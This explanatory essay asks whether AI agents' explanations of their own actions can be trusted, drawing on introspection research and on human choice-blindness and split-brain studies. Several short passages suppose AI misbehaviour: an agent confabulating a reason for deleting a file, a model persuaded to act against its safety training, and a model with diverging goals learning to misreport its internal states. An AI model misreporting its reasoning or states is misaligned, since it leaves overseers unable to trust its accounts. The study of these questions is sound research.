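# Confabulated intentions and the trustworthiness of AI explanations of actions

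## What would make an account of one's own action trustworthy?

To confabulate is to give a false or ungrounded account of oneself without intending to deceive. Psychologists and neurologists have studied confabulation in people for decades. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage do it, and so do healthy adults who explain a choice they never made. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also explain their own behaviour on request, usually fluently. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which issue commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision. When an agent does something odd, the easiest way to find out why is to ask it.

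Suppose a programmer has an agent tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes a settings file. When the programmer asks why, the agent answers that the file was an outdated duplicate that nothing in the project used. A careful colleague might have given the same reason.

The answer may be a true report, if the agent compared two files, judged one redundant and deleted it for that reason. If the agent misjudged the file as a duplicate, its judgement was bad but its report is still true. The answer may be a lie, if the agent represents the real reason somewhere and outputs a different one. It may be an honest mistake, for example if the agent deleted three files for three reasons and mixes two of them up. Or it may be a confabulation, for example if the agent deletes any file with "old" in its name and came up with the reason about duplicates only when the programmer asked for one.

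The wording would be the same in all four cases. Checking whether the file was a duplicate doesn't settle the matter either, because a confabulated reason can still be a good reason for deleting a file, and can even match the real one by luck. The test is whether the agent would have answered differently if it had deleted the file for another reason. A self-report that passes this test is grounded, and an explanation that names what actually produced the action is faithful. Post-hoc rationalization is constructing reasons to fit an action already settled on other grounds.

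"Why did you delete it?" also combines several questions: what the agent did, what it considered, what it intended, and what caused the action. The log records what the agent did and may record some of what it considered. A prior intention is a state that exists before the action, represents it and helps to cause it. This usage doesn't require the agent to be conscious. The causes of the action may include things that no intention represented, such as a habit left over from training. An agent could answer some of these questions correctly and others incorrectly. For example, it might correctly report that it registered the filename but have no information about whether the filename made a difference to the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on putting a model's internal states into words, makes the same distinction for people, who may be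 able to report information that figured in their thinking without having access to the process that used it.

### How a model answers a question about its past action

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, the text "so long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. An agent produces everything it writes this way, including a command to delete a file, which ordinary software around the model then executes.

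Between taking in the text and assigning the probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and uses lists of 16,384 numbers, so a layer-by-layer record of one token contains about two million numbers. The output token is one choice from a vocabulary of 128,000, or roughly 17 bits of information. Most of what the model computes on the way to an action therefore never appears in the text.

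Information moves from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention. Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2025 draft of the same textbook, set out the steps. At every position the model computes three lists of numbers from the activations: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the match scores into weights α that add up to one. It then sums the values in those proportions:

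output at *i* = Σ α(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*), where α(*i*, *j*) = softmax of query(*i*) · key(*j*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns scores into weights. Each layer of a model has many such attention heads working in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

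The computation that produced the delete command is over by the time the programmer asks about the deleted file. The software appends the question to the transcript, and the model begins predicting the tokens of an answer. This new computation has access to the transcript, which contains the command and whatever the agent wrote before it. It also has access, through attention, to the cached states from just before the deletion, when the model was computing which command to issue.

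A model could explain its action in several ways. It might give whatever reason best fits the transcript, much as an outsider would. It might work out afresh what it would do in that situation and why. Or it might draw on the earlier internal states that represented the coming action. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, treats recomputing and consulting the earlier state as two ends of a spectrum, and reports evidence that some Claude models rely on earlier states when they disown a word that someone else inserted into their response. Only an answer that draws on the earlier state reports a prior intention. The other methods would produce an equally fluent answer even if there had been no such intention.

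Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that anyone can give one model's conversation history to a different model, which will continue as if the earlier responses were its own. If a company switched its agent to another vendor's model between the deletion and the question, it would still get a reason, but from a model that took no part in the decision and has no access to the old model's states. Comșa and Shanahan partly avoid this problem by having their models act and report within a single response.

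The cache also doesn't record which tokens the model produced, since the same model can rebuild an identical cache from the same text. If someone else had typed the delete command into the agent's turn, the cached states for that command would be the same as if the model had produced it. The only internal clue to authorship is whether the states just before the command already favoured it.

Even if an earlier state did favour the action, the model may be unable to report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned models on a decision task and found that the models could come to report their learned preferences accurately without any training on self-report. As this happened, the representations of the preferences shifted to earlier layers. They consider this consistent with the idea that a model can report a preference only if it is represented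 where the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing can use it. If so, a model could act on a state that it cannot describe.

Researchers have a handful of tools for telling these possibilities apart:

- A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it.
- Steering means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs, to push its processing in some direction. When the pattern stands for a known concept, such as bread or the ocean, researchers call this concept injection.
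- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information off the activations, for instance whether a sentence is positive or negative. Finding the information there doesn't show that the model uses it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, urge care about what conclusions its mere presence can support.
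- A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action. It is text, so the model can reread it later like any other part of the transcript.

Researchers can use steering to test whether cached states can carry information into a later answer that the visible text does not. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept only while it computed the cache for a fixed opening exchange. They then switched the steering off and asked, in a second turn, whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the cache could change the answer. When they asked the question without an explanatory document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier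 states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

So the channel exists, but it is unclear how much models use it in ordinary conversation, because the experimenters planted these states and the result depended heavily on the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same explanatory document cut detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An agent that could consult its earlier states about the deleted file might still not do so when a user simply asks why the file was deleted.

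### Three definitions of introspection

Introspection, in everyday use, is looking inward at one's own mind. Philosophers often tie it to privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to go by your face, your words or a measurement. For a language model, privileged access would be information about its own states that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence lacks. Researchers disagree about how much privileged access a self-report needs to count as introspection.

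Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four criteria. The first is accuracy, which means the description of the internal state has to be true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge they don't have, or describe a different method of calculation from the one they used.

The next requirement is grounding, which means that the description depends causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it would say so because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. Training a model to describe itself accurately doesn't guarantee grounding, because the model may learn to produce the right answer without using the state in question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) is an attempt to prevent this through training.

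Lindsey's third criterion, internality, rules out influence that runs through the model's own output. Suppose a user has persuaded a model to act against its safety training, and the model infers this from how strange its recent replies look. Its conclusion may be correct and may depend on the facts in the right way, but anyone reading the replies could have drawn it.

The last criterion, and the hardest to pin down, is metacognitive representation. Lindsey requires that the model internally represent the fact that it is in a given state, before or while making the report. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is inclined to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about" and then produces "love". The report is accurate, it depends on the state, and the influence was internal. But the inclination completed the sentence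 without the model having represented its own state up to that point.

Lindsey concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last point. They ask the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, so merely naming the concept is not enough. Other researchers have still used the criteria. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies them one at a time, in a set-up where the experimenters know whether and where they intervened and the model has written nothing beforehand from which it could infer the answer.

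Comșa and Shanahan require much less. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They don't require the process to be direct or private, partly because human introspection may be neither. On one family of accounts, people understand themselves by applying to their own behaviour the theory of mind they use on others.

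Comșa and Shanahan's definition still excludes a lot. They had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included having "read the poem aloud several times", which Gemini had no means of doing. Other parts could, on a charitable reading, correspond to something in the model's processing, but Comșa and Shanahan judge that the description as a whole is best explained as an imitation of how human writers talk about their work.

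They accept a different report, in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The model had no direct access to the setting, but the setting influenced the answer through the sentence, and their definition requires only that causal connection. Gemini was not always right, and they offer the case as an illustration without claiming how often this works.

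Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think that a causal link between an internal state and an accurate report of it is not enough for introspection. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, looks at the thermometer and correctly announces a fever. The state and the report are causally linked, but nobody would call this introspection. They propose instead that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that needs no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge. The limit on computation matters because a third party with full access to the activations might eventually work out almost anything about a model, so the fair comparison is with what an outsider could learn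 using the same amount of computation.

They then reran the temperature task on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They also varied the request, asking for a factual, a plain or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Nearly every time, the models reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second study, each model judged its own temperature and that of the others from the prompt and the sentence. The models were no more accurate about themselves than about each other, and neither kind of judgement was better than chance.

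A correct "HIGH" from Gemini therefore counts as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition but not under Song and colleagues' definition, because any reader of the sentence could have made the same guess. It also meets Lindsey's accuracy and grounding criteria but not the internality criterion. If the verdicts in the experiments are no better than chance across a wider set of prompts, many of them fail Comșa and Shanahan's lighter definition too, because they are wrong.

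The stricter definitions also disagree with each other about some cases. The stimulated model that produces "I am thinking about love" fails Lindsey's fourth criterion, but it plausibly passes the test of Song and colleagues, since an outsider reading the conversation would have had no easy way of knowing. If the agent explains the deletion by working out afresh what it would do with such a folder, it may well be right. But Song and colleagues do not count that as introspection, because anyone with access to the same model could give it the same folder and see what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed on whether today's models ever have privileged access in the stricter sense.

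How much of this the programmer needs depends on the question. An answer read off the log is fine if the programmer is asking what the agent did, and it hardly matters that somebody else could have read the log too. But if the question is what the agent intended, an answer that draws only on the transcript is worth about as much as a guess from a second model that has read it. An agent with excellent access to its earlier states could still lie about them. Lindsey raises the possibility that a model which can recognise where its goals diverge from its developers' goals could also learn to misreport its internal states.

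## How do people justify choices they did not make?

If somebody types a delete command into an agent's turn and then asks why it deleted the file, the agent has to explain an action it never chose. Since 2005, psychologists have used a card trick to put people in a similar position, by presenting them with an outcome they didn't choose as if they had chosen it. Most of the time, people fail to notice and give a reason for choosing it. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

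### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) describe the first experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They told 120 people that the study was about facial attractiveness. Each person looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the photograph showed the woman the person had not chosen.

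The experimenter held up two cards, each with a second card showing the opposite face hidden behind it. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden card across, covering the original with his sleeve. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* explains that nobody saw the card left behind because it had a black back and lay on a black tabletop, while the card the participant picked up had a red back. The face was out of sight for about two seconds.

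Some participants had two seconds to study each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swapped trials. Participants gave some sign at the time that something was wrong in 46 of these trials (13%).

The researchers then tried to find swaps that people had noticed without mentioning. They asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspect photographs. They gave credit for a correct pick even if the person also picked unswapped photographs. On this generous count, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The opening question, which asked whether anything had seemed odd, added only one trial to the original 46.

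Before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked everyone who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice secretly swapped faces in a hypothetical experiment. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would.

Some of the reasons people gave cannot have been their reasons for choosing. One man said of the woman on his card, "I like [her] earrings!", though according to Scientific American the woman he had chosen wore none. Other people gave reasons that fitted their original choice instead, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many reasons, such as "She has a nice face", fitted both women, so we can't tell from the wording whether they were confabulated or remembered.

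Raters who did not know which trials were swapped found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the reasons for swapped and real choices were. The scores were near the middle of the scale, so the lack of difference was not due to everyone giving bland reasons. Participants were no more likely to laugh or to fail to give a reason after a swap. They did question their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the reports on swapped faces.

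Raters might miss subtler differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues collected a second set of reasons from 80 people in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. This time the experimenter encouraged some of them to keep talking for up to a minute, in case made-up reasons were harder to sustain. These longer answers averaged 97 words, compared with 20 for the rest. The researchers then compared 163 reports on swapped faces with 228 on real choices, using counts of various kinds of words and latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts by the words they contain. They found very few differences. One participant, explaining a choice they had not made, said that the woman reminded them of a good friend.

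### Jam, morals and votes

Faces could be a special case, since people find them hard to describe. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. Each jar was two small jars glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at either end. One experimenter chatted to the shopper while another put the lid back on and turned the jar over. When the shopper tasted from the favourite's jar again, they got the other jam.

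Shoppers objected at once to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. The researchers also counted a swap as detected if the shopper later claimed to have noticed it or said the second sample was somehow stronger or sweeter, which brought both totals to about a third. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who got what they had chosen.

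People expect to know where they stand on moral questions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

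They did better than the shoppers, correcting 41% of the reversals on the spot and 47% in all. But 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the arguments from the transcripts. By their unanimous ratings, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried to change people's voting intentions during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants stated how they intended to vote and answered 12 questions on which the left and right coalitions disagreed. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Among 113 participants, this altered an average of 6.8 answers per person. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers that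 they had to justify. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

When the experimenter asked again how they would vote, these participants had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the other side on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 1.7 in a control group with genuine answers. One in ten switched from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The researchers estimated that 48% of people were open to changing coalition, while polls at the time suggested 10% at most. The 48% is a little generous because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The study also measured the shift by a mark on a line a few minutes later, which may not predict how people would vote.

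*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich et al., 2017) repeated the procedure in Buenos Aires shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election, but did not find the same shift in votes. The 56 participants noticed 40% of the altered answers, and none changed their voting intention. Some cited strong feelings about the other party, while others gave roundabout reasons why the questions had missed what they really believed. In an online version completed by 3,106 people, participants accepted 55% of the altered answers. Voting intentions changed for 5% of this group and 3.9% of the controls, which was not a significant difference. So people can accept a false record of their opinions without changing their decision to match it.

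*Depolarizing American voters* found that giving US voters false feedback about their survey answers led them to see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

### What makes people notice

Studies differ on whether people catch a swap more easily when the two options are very different. In the first experiment, participants missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. But shoppers caught more swaps in the least similar pairs of jams and teas than in the most similar ones. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which used photographs on a computer screen, also found that the difference between the options mattered a good deal. Unlimited time helped participants in the face experiment catch swaps, but having five seconds instead of two did not.

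People are also more likely to notice a changed answer when they have a strong opinion on the specific question. In the moral survey, people were more likely to correct a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement, though they still missed 31% of reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. In Argentina, supporters of the governing party were better than opposition voters at catching changes to their answers on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at catching changes on corruption. But Swedes who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were no better than others at catching altered answers.

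Raising the stakes has done little to help people notice that their choice was swapped. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift, expecting them to pay closer attention. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea, shoppers promised a gift caught fewer swaps (19.6%) than those who were not (46.3%). *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports a similar lack of effect.

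None of these participants had reason to be on their guard. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told that the task was to detect them. People who caught one swap also became suspicious and watched more closely afterwards. The low detection rates therefore reflect how people keep track of their choices when they expect nothing to go wrong, which is most of the time.

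The largest improvement in noticing swaps came from an interview. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the swap procedure in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but for some choices an expert helped participants describe how they had chosen. They put the usual rate of missed swaps at 79.6%, whereas participants who had this help caught 80% of them. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

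The detection rate alone is not enough to support the second half of that conclusion. To notice a swap, a person only has to remember which face they chose, and a careful interview may help them remember the face without revealing what made it attractive. The result is good evidence that people can know what they chose if somebody helps them attend to it, but weaker evidence that they can know why they chose it.

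Most of these experiments leave one cue unaltered, the person's own movement. The participant points at the left-hand card and receives the left-hand card, so nothing about the action feels wrong. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, separated the movement from the outcome. Their 80 participants saw two faces on a screen for three seconds. Card backs then covered the faces, and the participants moved a cursor to the one they wanted. Sometimes the computer swapped the faces, sometimes it dragged the cursor to the wrong card, and sometimes it did both, so that the cursor ended up on the wrong card but the participant still got the right face.

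When the computer only swapped the faces, participants accepted 77% of the wrong ones. When it dragged the cursor to the wrong card and showed them the wrong face, they accepted 27%. When it both swapped the faces and dragged the cursor, they rejected the face they had originally wanted in 59% of the trials, with very high confidence. With no interference, they rejected only 1.6%.

According to a common theory of action, the brain compares the outcome with the goal, and people feel responsible for the outcome when the two match. Participants should then have felt responsible for getting the face they wanted, however it arrived. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may instead use a shortcut, such as "if my cursor went to the wrong position, this cannot be my choice". Their data do not show whether people follow such a rule or weigh the movement against other cues. Either way, people can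 apparently judge whether a choice was theirs from how the action went, without consulting any record of what they wanted.

### Noticing without saying so

A participant who notices the swap may keep quiet because contradicting an experimenter is awkward and the choice hardly matters. Grassi and colleagues add that a good card trick gives people reason to doubt themselves, since insisting on their original choice would mean believing that a photograph had changed in their hands. The psychologists Moore and Haggard raised the possibility that participants notice the swap without reporting it as early as 2006.

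The Lund researchers behind the original experiments have several replies. Jarrett (2005), in *Why did I do that?*, relays Johansson's view that the interviews afterwards ruled out mere fear of speaking up. Many participants were astonished when they learned of the trick, and they would have had to fake that surprise if they had already noticed it. In the moral survey, participants could easily object by saying they had ticked the wrong box, and those who caught a reversal usually said that they must have misread the statement. Vogel and colleagues add that repeated studies have found no link between choice blindness and social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Their own participants could press a button marked "I actually prefer the other face" without having to contradict anyone, but still accepted most of the swapped faces.

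Grassi and colleagues looked for a sign that people had noticed a swapped choice, one that didn't depend on what they chose to report. Pupils widen with arousal and surprise, so the team measured them in two experiments, with 41 and 23 participants. Each person made 30 choices between pictures, and eight times the computer showed them the rejected picture as if they had chosen it. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before they had to explain the choice. Afterwards the team revealed the manipulation and asked participants to identify the swapped trials and say whether they had held anything back.

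Participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. The team calls this conclusive evidence of covert detection and doubts that choice blindness is as general as its discoverers believed.

It now seems hard to deny that people sometimes notice a swap and keep quiet, but how often they do so is unclear. Only 11 participants in the first pupil experiment had data on swaps they never reported, either at the time or later, so the crucial comparison rests on few people. Eight swaps in 30 trials is also a higher rate than three in 15, and gives people more chances to become suspicious. Earlier pupil recordings by the Lund group pointed the other way, showing marked differences between reported and unreported swaps.

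A dilated pupil also doesn't show that a person knows what happened. Part of the brain may register a mismatch without affecting the person's judgement about what they chose. The Argentine data fit this possibility. Of the 816 online participants who caught neither of their two altered answers, 60% expressed less confidence in both of them than in their unaltered answers. When Rieznik and colleagues compared answers at similar points on the agreement scale, average confidence was still lower for undetected alterations (74 out of 100) than for genuine answers (80). They call this unconscious detection. The shoppers in Lund showed no such drop in confidence, so the effect may depend on the material or on the much larger Argentine sample.

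Asking people afterwards which trials were swapped has a similar weakness. Somebody who has just learned of the trick can remember which picture they preferred and work out that the other one had been swapped in, without having noticed at the time. In the trials counted as undetected, most plausibly some people noticed and said nothing, some had a faint sense that something was off, and some noticed nothing. For the experiments with reversed moral opinions, noticing the swap and keeping quiet is a poor explanation of what people went on to do, because a person who wants to avoid a fuss can mumble something without making a convincing case for the other side.

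### Wrong about the old choice, or right about a new one?

Suppose a shopper picks the grapefruit jam, unknowingly tastes cinnamon-apple instead, and explains that she prefers it because it is less bitter. On the usual interpretation, she is mistaken about her own choice and credits herself with a preference she doesn't have. Philosophers have proposed an alternative, that her choice has changed. Because she believes she picked this jam, she finds things to like about it and comes to prefer it. On this view, she reports a real but very new preference and doesn't realize that it has replaced another.

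The two interpretations make different predictions. If her choice has changed, she should pick the cinnamon-apple when she chooses again. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested this with faces and is among the main evidence that a swap can shift later preferences. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, people often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Some shifts have lasted at least a week. But Vogel and colleagues found no significant shift after a swap alone. People did turn against the face they first preferred when the cursor had gone astray. Their odds of choosing it again then fell by a factor of about 2.6, even when that was the face they had been shown.

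The case that people really change their choice is probably strongest for moral and political opinions. People see reasons on both sides of most public questions, so a participant who has to defend the opposite answer may be persuaded by their own arguments. This seems to have happened to the Swedish voters who moved across the scale, but not to the Argentine voters, who accepted the altered answers and kept their candidate.

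The dispute matters less than it first appears for understanding why a person acted. "I like her earrings" may accurately report what the man liked while he held the card, but it is wrong on either interpretation as an explanation of why he had pointed a few seconds earlier. The woman he pointed to had no earrings, and a preference that formed after he pointed can't have been the intention behind his choice.

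Acceptance rates give a rough estimate of how strongly accepting a choice indicates that a person made it. People accept nearly all of their real choices. In the face experiment they also accepted at least 74% of the swapped ones, so accepting a face raises the odds that they chose it by a factor of at most about 1.35 (1 divided by 0.74). In the moral survey, where participants accepted 53% of the reversals, the factor is about 1.9. Once a person has accepted a choice, a fluent and confident reason adds almost no further evidence, because people give equally fluent and confident reasons for choices they didn't make.

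Johansson and colleagues suggest a more radical interpretation, in which confabulation is the norm and the claim that a report is truthful needs an argument. The similarity between the two sets of reasons doesn't establish this, because a person who remembers why they liked a face and a person who is making up a reason will both talk about eyes, hair and smiles. The experiments also suggest that people sometimes know what they chose. Participants corrected nearly half of the reversed moral answers and, with an interviewer's help, caught four out of five swapped faces. Outside the laboratory, people nearly always have the item they picked, so they will seldom go wrong by inferring their choice from what they are holding.

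## What do split-brain patients and patients who deny paralysis show about reported intentions?

With an interviewer's help, most people in the card experiments could remember which face they had picked. Surgery or a stroke can make this kind of knowledge harder to access. In a split-brain patient, the half of the brain that speaks may have no connection to the half that made the choice. By contrast, patients who deny that they are paralysed seem to form an intention to move, and then report a movement that never happened.

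### The shovel and the chicken shed

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres joining the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy that drugs don't control. Most patients behave normally around other people afterwards and say they feel unchanged, so researchers needed special tests to detect the operation's effects.

The tests rely on the brain's crossed wiring. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and has fine control of only the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. An experimenter who flashes a picture to the left of a patient's gaze therefore sends it to the right hemisphere, which can guide the left hand but can't talk.

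Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of these experiments, writes in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that patients said they saw nothing when a picture appeared on the left, but could easily point to a matching object. Touch gives similar results. Michael Miller of UC Santa Barbara says that if a patient has a comb in the left hand and is told only to use whatever is there, they will run it through their hair.

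In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied how patients explain actions guided by the silent hemisphere. They showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then had him point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, both good matches. When asked why he had picked these cards, he began, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken", according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a review of reasoning in the two hemispheres. He added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

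The part about the chicken may well be true, but the part about the shed is almost certainly false, because the shovel matched a snow scene that the speaking hemisphere had not received. The patient could base his explanation only on the claw he remembered and the sight of his left hand pointing at a shovel. A stranger with the same information might have come up with the same reason.

Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the ability to produce such explanations the interpreter. The hypothesis is that a system in the left hemisphere constantly looks for reasons for what happens, including the person's own actions, and produces one even when it has no information about the real cause. Gazzaniga believes the interpreter operates in everyone. "We're constantly explaining ourselves to ourselves," he says in BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*.

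His other evidence includes a guessing game that George Wolford of Dartmouth College used. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom the rest of the time, in random order. Anyone who always guesses the top will be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" at random on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Rats tend to settle on the top, and so do split-brain patients when they respond with the right hemisphere. When they respond with the left, they try to work out the sequence and always have a theory about it. In memory tests, too, the left hemisphere produces many false memories, unlike the right.

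These results are evidence that the left hemisphere tends to find order where there is none. They are weaker evidence that healthy people make up the reasons for their own actions, because in a healthy brain the corpus callosum is intact and the speaking hemisphere may have access to the real reason.

### How solid is the split-brain evidence?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about split-brain patients by testing a small group repeatedly over decades, and these patients' operations differed. Gazzaniga himself warns that the first three patients were unusual because their right hemispheres could process some language, which most people's can't. Another patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery.

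The shovel story is also a single exchange. Gazzaniga's article doesn't report how many patients took the test, how often they invented a reason, or how often they said they had no idea. The exchange shows that a person can immediately and fluently explain an action without access to its cause, but not how common this is, even among split-brain patients.

More recently, researchers have disputed how disconnected the hemispheres are. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree on the matter, reports that patients can indicate whether something has appeared anywhere in view, and where, with either hand and even in words. When the early patients said they saw nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

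Yair Pinto, one of the reviewers, had tested a patient whose performance depended on where a picture appeared, not on how he responded. The patient was better at matching pictures on the left, even when he answered aloud or with his right hand. The review concludes that perception is largely split in split-brain patients, while the control of responses seems to stay unified under some conditions. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a patient called DDC, similarly suggests that automatic processing is split but deliberate processing can be unified.

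This unity has several possible explanations. Some nerve pathways deeper in the brain survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over both arms. The hemispheres may also pass information through the body, as when one triggers a slight movement of the face or eyes that the other can detect. The unity can even be an illusion. Gazzaniga once flashed "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. But when the words were "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper instead of a tall building. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, and the two were combined only on the paper.

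Later tests of new patients gave results closer to the original ones. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy*, compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one who still had the splenium, its rearmost part. The three did well when the same hemisphere received the stimulus and controlled the response, and poorly when the task required both hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responding that Pinto's group had reported. The patient with the splenium behaved as if his whole corpus callosum were intact. Brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also suggest that a few fibres at the back are enough to integrate the two hemispheres.

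Time since surgery might explain part of the disagreement. Bekir and colleagues tested their patients one to six years after the operation, while many of the earlier patients had far longer to learn to compensate for the disconnection. But three patients are too few to settle this.

The usual reading of the shovel case probably holds whichever side of the dispute is right. Pinto's patient matched pictures to words far better when they appeared on the right, so even he had trouble saying what a picture on the left showed. A patient like him might know that a picture had flashed up on the left but be unable to say that it showed snow. Still, the dispute makes it harder to assume that no information crosses between the hemispheres, and some reasons that seem invented could contain a trace of the real one.

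### Patients who report movements they did not make

A stroke in the right hemisphere can paralyse the left side of the body. Some patients insist that they can move the paralysed arm, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) gives rates of 32% very soon after right-hemisphere damage and 5% at six months.

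*Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem* (Blakeslee, 2005) describes a conversation between the neuroscientist Anna Berti and a patient whose left arm lay motionless in her lap. Berti asked the patient whether she could raise the arm, and then whether she was raising it, and the patient said yes both times. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes another patient, who would try to make the movement and after a few seconds seem satisfied with the result.

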